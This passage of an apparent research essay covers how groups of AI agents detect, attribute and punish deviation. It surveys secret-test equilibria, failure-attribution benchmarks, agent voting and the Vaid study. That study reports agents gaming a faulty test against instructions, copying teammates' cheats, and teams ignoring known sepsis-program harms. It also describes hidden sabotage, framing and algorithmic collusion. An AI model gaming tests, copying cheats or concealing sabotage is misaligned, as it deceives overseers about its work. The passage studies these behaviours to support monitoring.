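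5. Otherwise, a new block starts with the same provider in focus.

In the heist, suppose provider B, which guides 80% of the burglars, is in focus while provider D secretly diverts 1% of the burglars to name the planner. In an ordinary round, B could easily have caused that 1%. But half of B's test moves tell all its burglars to name the planner. The total is then 81%, so the extra 1% must have come from someone else.

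The same rule can't clear provider D when the review reaches it. Acting alone, provider D can divert at most 10% of the burglars. If it keeps deviating often, it exceeds the limit of 3p and the others punish it. It can escape punishment indefinitely by deviating rarely, but then it gains little.

Keeping that gain small requires long blocks. For the heist with ε = 0.1, the conditions in the proof require p to be below about 0.13%, or one test in 780 rounds, and each block to last at least two million rounds. At one round per second, a block would take at least 23 days. The proof isn't designed to find the shortest possible blocks, so a different version might work with shorter ones.

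#### Can another provider frame the one in focus?

Provider D might deviate on purpose to get provider B convicted, because providers D and P would then collect the reward for accusing burglars.

Provider D could frame provider B, but trying to would be risky. Provider B makes about 2,600 tests in a block of two million rounds. Provider D would have to add about 5,500 unusual rounds to push the count over the limit, and the chance that none of them coincides with a test that reveals the excess is about 3%. If any does, the interference clears provider B and brings the review closer to provider D.

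Shaki and colleagues show that, in general, the expected number of blocks in which a provider deviates heavily before its own review has an upper bound that doesn't depend on δ. The gain from framing therefore becomes negligible for a patient provider. But an innocent provider may still be wrongly punished some of the time. It also has a small chance, at most 0.14% per block with these numbers, of being convicted because it happened to make too many tests.

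### How secret tests get past joint rationality

Joint rationality limits what a group can enforce when it must punish several suspects together. But the theorem covers some payoffs that fail the version of this condition in Laclau and Tomala's 2017 result.

The tolerance ε doesn't explain the difference. If the suspects had indistinguishable deviations worth more to them than the agreement, at least one would gain some fixed amount by deviating, and a small enough ε would rule out a gain that large.

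The tests need to be random and secret. Laclau and Tomala's players don't randomise, so a deviator can predict when another player is due to do something unusual and behave well in that round.

In the scanning example, suppose the owner announces how many scans are missing, and everyone sees who gives each hour to whom. If all three agents are due to scan and one scan is missing, any of them could be responsible, but if one agent is due to skip and two scans are missing, that agent is innocent. Without randomising, the group can therefore keep all three under suspicion only while two of them scan, which gives them a total of 3 − 0.6 = 2.4. Joint rationality requires the agreed payoffs to add up to at least 2.4, so the group can enforce at most two scans per round on average.

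The group can enforce nearly all three scans with secret tests, in which the agent in focus occasionally skips its scan without warning. If two scans are missing in such a round, the group knows that another agent skipped too. The tests don't help if the owner announces only that something is missing, because the group then can't tell one missing scan from two.

A mediator could make the tests more precise by ordering them privately, as in Renault and Tomala's model, because it would then know which missing scans were tests. In Shaki and colleagues' construction, only the agent under review knows this, so it can pass off a few deviations as tests.

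Their equilibrium is weaker than Laclau and Tomala's in two other ways. First, it doesn't give a provider a strict incentive to carry out its tests. Their outline describes a penalty for having too few unusual rounds as well as too many, but the detailed strategy only includes the penalty for too many. A provider that skipped every test would gain very little, and the tolerance ε permits gains that small, but the group could then no longer clear that provider.

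Second, it is a Nash equilibrium and may rely on empty threats, whereas Laclau and Tomala's equilibria are perfect. The other providers minmax a convicted provider without receiving a reward afterwards. They would do so willingly in the heist, where accusing another provider's clients raises their own payoffs, but they might refuse in a game where punishing lowered their payoffs.

### What happens when the numbers are slightly wrong

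The clearing rule compares what happened with the most that one provider could have caused, so it depends on knowing each provider's share. Suppose the others believe provider B guides 80% of burglars when it guides 82%. Any test that sends all of B's burglars to name the planner then looks like an excess, and B can clear itself even when guilty. If they believe B's share is 85% when it is 80%, provider D can divert 4% of burglars without ever producing an excess. So providers would have a reason to understate how many clients they guide.

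Shaki and colleagues say that the theorem extends to large finite populations, and to shares that vary at random if everyone knows the probabilities. But the evidence is then noisy. If a round has 10,000 burglars drawn at random, the share that provider B guides typically varies by about 0.4 percentage points. A 1% diversion is visible against this variation, but a 0.1% diversion is not, at least in a single round. Providers would also see different samples of games, so they might disagree about whether an excess had occurred and which of them was now in focus.

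The tests also work only if clients do what their providers tell them. Shaki and colleagues cite evidence that people often follow AI advice, including a study in which participants agreed with ChatGPT's wrong answers in 9 of 13 cases, but the tests need clients to comply far more reliably than that. If 1% of burglars named the planner on their own initiative, the tests would soon clear every provider, guilty or not. Clients who can switch providers are another problem, because the shares then change in response to how the providers behave.

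Shaki and colleagues also assume that each provider pursues the total payoff of its clients. They present this as a possible future, since today's models generally aim to help one user at a time. If copies of a model serve their users separately, the provider isn't a single player, and punishing it deters the copies only if it then changes how they behave.

Finally, the theorem covers deviations by only one provider. Suppose providers B and D both tell all their burglars to name the planner in every round. Then 90% of burglars name the planner, which is more than any provider could cause alone, so the rule clears the provider in focus in every block and nobody is punished. Provider B averages 0.70 and provider D 0.63, while provider P, which kept the agreement, averages −1.42.

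## What tests of AI agents show about noticing, naming and punishing deviators

An equilibrium strategy specifies what each agent should check, whom it should suspect and when it should punish. The theorems show when no agent would gain by departing from that strategy, but they assume that every agent is able to follow it. Researchers have begun to test this ability in language-model agents. Most of the tests use teams with a common goal, so they measure how well agents notice and attribute failures when no agent has a reason to ignore or lie about them.

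### Noticing problems in a team

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, compared single agents with teams of nine agents that all ran the same model. In one task, the agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to an infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and cost at most $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500, so catching 27 of the 28 cases among the 100 test patients, the fewest that met the 95% target, cost at least $1,445 per patient. The program couldn't meet both targets, so the agents had to decide how far to favour safety over cost.

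In each team, a manager divided the program into eight modules and gave them to eight coders, who couldn't message one another. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Claude models tested, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and 5 points or less for the other two models. But in a second task, a news recommender meant to keep out misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the others had gaps of 12 to 17 points. So a model's results on its own, or in one team task, don't predict how a team of its copies will behave in another task.

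Srinivasan and colleagues attribute most of the sepsis gap to *diffusion of responsibility*. Teams tested the whole program less often than single agents did. When team members saw the program miss cases, they were more likely to ignore the problem, explain it away or leave it to someone else.

Averaged over the models, single agents' programs caught 24 percentage points more of the cases. Adjusting for whether any agent tested the whole program reduces this difference to 18 points. Also adjusting for whether any agent discovered the harm reduces the difference to 17 points, and adding whether any agent tried to fix the harm reduces it to 4. Failing to act on a known problem seems to have mattered more than failing to notice it, although how much each adjustment reduces the difference depends on the order of the adjustments.

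Witnesses to a deviation could fail in the same way. If agents 2 and 4 both see agent 3 exceed its quota, each may leave the report to the other. This would happen in Benso's protocol if sending a message even slightly reduced an agent's payoff. Agents in the sepsis teams neglected problems even though they had no such loss to avoid.

Having coders review one another's work didn't reliably close the gap, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Telling every coder that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system didn't either. Appointing one coder as safety lead, with authority to change any file, raised the share of cases caught by 26 points over the ordinary team. The gain was 32 points when the manager also wrote a safety specification for everyone, and only this combination worked reliably across the models.

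These results support assigning each agent a specific monitor, as Ben-Porath and Kahneman do, rather than relying on whoever happens to see a deviation. But if the monitor is the only witness, the other agents must again weigh its word against the accused agent's. The safety lead avoided this problem because it could repair the program itself without having to convince anyone that a teammate was to blame.

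### Naming the responsible agent from a log

In *failure attribution*, a model reads the log of a multi-agent run that failed, then names the agent responsible and the step where that agent made the decisive error. The decisive error is the earliest one whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. Human experts labelled the logs in Who&When, the benchmark that established this task in 2025. When the benchmark was released, the best method for naming the agent was right in 53.5% of cases, and the best method for finding the step in 14.2%.

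*BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) reports much better results for finding the decisive step. On the two parts of Who&When, its method identified the right agent in 66.7% and 58.6% of cases and the right step in 54.0% and 31.0%. The method estimates which earlier steps each step relied on, checks whether the agent used that information correctly, and then chooses the decisive step using the whole log.

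The middle step matters because an agent that passes on an error looks much like the agent that introduced it. In one of their examples, a program correctly finds that the two US presidential birthplaces farthest apart are Braintree and Honolulu. An agent misreads the result as Honolulu and Quincy, and the error reaches the final answer. Knowing which steps depend on which doesn't reveal who made the mistake. In their tests, information about dependencies alone gave mixed results, while adding the checks on how agents used their sources improved step accuracy by 2.4 to 3.4 points. Agents in the computing pool have a similar problem under contagion, because an agent that exceeds its quota may be responding to an earlier violation.

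Errors that researchers insert seem easier to find than natural ones. The benchmark *Who&When Pro* contains 12,326 failed runs, each made by replaying a successful run up to some point and then inserting an error. According to *ReCast* (2026), the benchmark keeps only runs in which the error turned success into failure, so the cause of each failure is known. Guo and colleagues' method identified the right agent in 84.0% of runs of this kind from Magentic-One, a general-purpose multi-agent system. It did so in 58.6% of the natural failures in Who&When from a system based on Magentic-One, although the two sets of runs also differ in other ways.

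Incomplete logs make attribution harder. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, collected 220 failed runs with complete records of what each agent received and produced. An AI agent that could search these records named the responsible component in 66% of cases and the decisive step in 30%. With only the outputs and no description of the system, accuracy fell to 54% for the component and 17% for the step. Rerunning the system to test possible explanations raised step accuracy from 30% to 33%.

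Better-trained models can improve on such results. In *When Harnesses Evolve, Which Models Should Follow?*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026) adapted a model with 9 billion parameters together with the software around it. On Chen and colleagues' benchmark, the adapted model was 14 points more accurate than the larger DeepSeek-V4-Pro at naming the responsible component.

#### What wrong names do to deterrence

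The difference between 66% and 54% would matter a great deal in the scanning example, where an agent saves 0.3 by skipping its scan and the other two then withhold their hours from it for one round. Suppose the agents rely on a tool that names the deviator with probability p and otherwise names either innocent agent with equal probability. The named agent loses 1, and its own hour still goes to one of the other two, so each of them gains 0.5 on average. An agent that skips its scan therefore expects to lose p − 0.5(1 − p) in the next round.

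| Evidence behind the name | Chance that it is right | Lowest δ that deters skipping |
|---|---|---|
| The owner knows who skipped | 100% | 0.30 |
| Accuracy with complete records | 66% | 0.61 |
| Accuracy with outputs only | 54% | 0.97 |
| A random guess | 33% | None |

The accuracy figures come from other tasks, so the thresholds only illustrate how sensitive deterrence is to errors. A longer punishment would lower the thresholds in the middle two rows, but a wrongly named agent would lose more.

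#### When several agents could be responsible

Which agent is at fault sometimes depends on the definition of fault. Suppose one agent invents a fact, and a second agent assigned to catch such errors misses it. Under Who&When's definition, the first agent is at fault, because its error came earlier and correcting it would have saved the run. Under Chen and colleagues' definition, the second is at fault, because the run was recoverable until that agent missed the error. Punishers using different definitions could read the same log correctly and still target different agents, so an agreement has to specify whether a monitor that misses a deviation also counts as a deviator, as the proofs do.

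Experts also disagree. Before discussing their answers, Chen and colleagues' annotators had an agreement score of 0.72 on the responsible component and 0.64 on the step, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that many failures have several reasonable explanations, and that benchmarks with one correct answer understate what models can do. This is encouraging for debugging, but a group that wants to punish one agent still has to decide which agent to blame.

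### Letting the agents vote

The agents that took part in a run can also try to work out who was responsible. In *POIROT*, Dellibarda Varela, Sendra-Arranz and colleagues (2026) tested this with a simulated trading firm of twelve agents. In each run, they gave one agent a fault, such as inventing a corporate scandal or reporting false revenues. They then compared the judgment of a single model that read the whole log with the votes of the twelve agents, and varied what each agent saw before voting.

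| How the group chose a name | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | GPT-OSS 120B | GPT-OSS 20B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model reads the whole log | 53.9% | 33.3% | 40.2% |
| Agents write their own reports, then vote privately | 85.3% | 83.3% | 66.7% |
| Agents also read one another's reports before voting | 36.3% | 34.3% | 53.9% |
| Agents also question one another before voting | 66.7% | 48.0% | 50.0% |

Private votes were much more accurate than the single model but used 14 to 23 times as many tokens. Sharing reports before the vote removed all or nearly all of this advantage in accuracy for DeepSeek and GPT-OSS 120B, and about half of it for GPT-OSS 20B. Most agents' reports mentioned a harmless oddity in the trading data, which included financial results dated later than the simulated day. After reading these reports, many agents still voted for their original suspect but also voted for the analyst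 who handled the data. The analyst then got at least as many votes as the real culprit.

When DeepSeek agents shared their reports, the share of unanimous votes rose from 0% to 55%, but accuracy fell by 49 points. Agents need to agree on a target to punish jointly, and talking helped them agree, but often on an innocent agent. The agents might have common knowledge of the vote's result without knowing who was at fault.

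This favours protocols in which agents commit to their reports before they see anyone else's. Ben-Porath and Kahneman's monitors announce what they saw at the same time as the agents they watch make their own announcements, and a group could also collect the votes in Laclau's construction simultaneously. Where accusations pass from neighbour to neighbour, as in Benso's protocol, each agent should apply the fixed rule for accepting them rather than judge for itself who seems suspicious.

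In these tests, an agent's vote didn't affect its own payoff, so a guilty agent had nothing to gain by framing another. One fault resembled a concealed deviation. An agent assigned to argue for an investment appeared to do so while systematically undermining the case. Even after sharing reports and questioning one another, the agents identified it by vote in only 3 of 51 runs. A deviator in the pool could hide in a similar way, and the agents judging it might have only part of the log. Accuracy on ordinary mistakes in complete logs therefore probably overstates how well agents would identify a deviator that tries to hide.

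### Learning to punish

Pricing algorithms provide some evidence that software can learn to punish without being told to. In 2021, the economists Emilio Calvano, Giacomo Calzolari, Vincenzo Denicolò and Sergio Pastorello placed simple learning algorithms in a simulated market where a low price could mean either that a rival had deviated or that demand was weak. The algorithms couldn't communicate, but after long training they learned to collude, and they responded to low prices with price wars that were harsh at first and then faded.

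Weak demand set off these price wars too, so false alarms hurt the algorithms, as they hurt the agents with the noisy meter. The algorithms had learned to use a temporary collective punishment, which doesn't require knowing why the price fell. But they learned it by playing the same game a very large number of times, while a language-model agent usually enters a new group with fixed weights.

In *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, Kang (2026) proves that language-model agents without special training eventually come close to a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game if they learn the others' strategies from past play and their responses become nearly optimal. Kang also cites market experiments in which language-model agents kept prices above the competitive level. The results depended on how the agents' instructions were worded and whether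 the agents could communicate.

Kang's proof requires agents to look ahead. An agent that only predicts the others' next actions and chooses its best reply will reach an equilibrium of the stage game. In the computing pool, such an agent exceeds its quota because it ignores punishment in later rounds. Kang ran the open model Qwen 3.5-27B against copies of itself in five repeated games, and the results matched the prediction that agents need to compare long-term plans to sustain cooperation.

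The theorem assumes perfect monitoring. One extension covers agents that don't know the payoffs in advance and see only noisy values of their own payoffs, but this adds uncertainty only about payoffs, not about who did what. With the four partial logs, agent 1 has no record of agent 3's actions to learn its strategy from. Even with a complete log, convergence to an equilibrium doesn't guarantee compliance, because everyone overusing the pool is also an equilibrium.

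### Agents that copy a deviation

Contagion deters deviation because agents that see a deviation then deviate themselves. Vaid (2026) found in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* that language-model agents often respond to cheating by cheating, though not to punish anyone.

Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents on programming problems in which one test was wrong, so correct code failed it. The instructions forbade agents from writing code just to pass that test. They could submit honest code or stop and explain the problem. Most experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. When Luna agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of earlier submissions, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat that the system had accepted, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

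Rejecting cheats gave limited protection. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw those cheats still cheated. In another, copying fell from 96% to 68% when agents saw a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance of a cheat and penalised the cheater. The agents had no stated payoffs, so this measures how they reacted to news of a penalty, not whether the threat of a real loss would deter them.

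Models differed widely in how they responded to cheating. When they could see one accepted cheat, 86% of GPT-4.1 agents cheated, compared with 9% when they saw none. For GPT-5.6 Terra, the share rose from 17% to 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. A strategy that relies on agents responding to deviations in the same way could therefore work when all the agents run on one model but fail when they run on different models.

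#### Whether copying can deter

Copying can act as a punishment if it hurts the first deviator. In the pool, each additional agent over quota lowers agent 3's payoff by 0.5. Suppose agent 3 deviates for one round and each of the other three copies it in the next round with probability 94%. Agent 3 gains 0.5 and then expects to lose 3 × 0.94 × 0.5 = 1.41. If it anticipated this reaction, one round of copying would deter it when δ ≥ 0.35. If the probability were only 34%, as after the AI reviewer's rejections, the threshold would be 0.98. Marking the deviation as unacceptable would then weaken deterrence by reducing copying.

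In Vaid's programming tasks, by contrast, copying a cheat doesn't hurt the first cheater. It wouldn't in the scanning example either, where a skipped scan harms only the server's owner. Copying there would spread the violation without deterring it.

Targeted punishment has a different problem, because the other agents must keep the agreement among themselves while they punish. Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. The agents that see a deviation are thus also the most likely to copy it. If a deviator's two neighbours in a ring each copied it independently with probability 44%, the chance that at least one did so would be 69%. Most folk theorems assume a single deviator, and that assumption would then fail soon after the first deviation.

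#### Warnings and public records

Honest agents can slow the spread of cheating if they speak up early. In Vaid's networks, the share of cheaters on the first problem rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds when honest agents stayed silent, but reached only 12% when they posted warnings. In smaller teams, 20% of agents cheated after a warning about a cheat that the system had neither accepted nor rejected, compared with 82% after the same warning about an accepted cheat. A slow protocol can therefore let cheating spread, as well as giving a deviator extra rounds to exploit before its punishment begins.

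Two warnings reduced cheating more than one did. When agents could see one cheater, 61 of 80 cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. Warnings in the team chat reduced cheating, but a note in the shared record made little difference.

A public record of deviations can therefore help a group punish deviators, but it can also show members how to deviate. Agents seem to copy deviations partly because an accepted deviation looks permitted and partly because the record contains working code. A group could publish the deviator's name and penalty but keep the method out of the shared record. Vaid suggests testing whether removing rejected cheats stops cheating from spreading.

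In Vaid's networks, only some agents see a cheat, and the agents can't punish it. Kang's repeated games allow punishment, but every agent sees every action. A test of enforcement under private monitoring would have to combine limited visibility with the ability to punish. For instance, the same four agents could share a computing pool under three conditions, with a complete log, with only a meter, and with partial logs.
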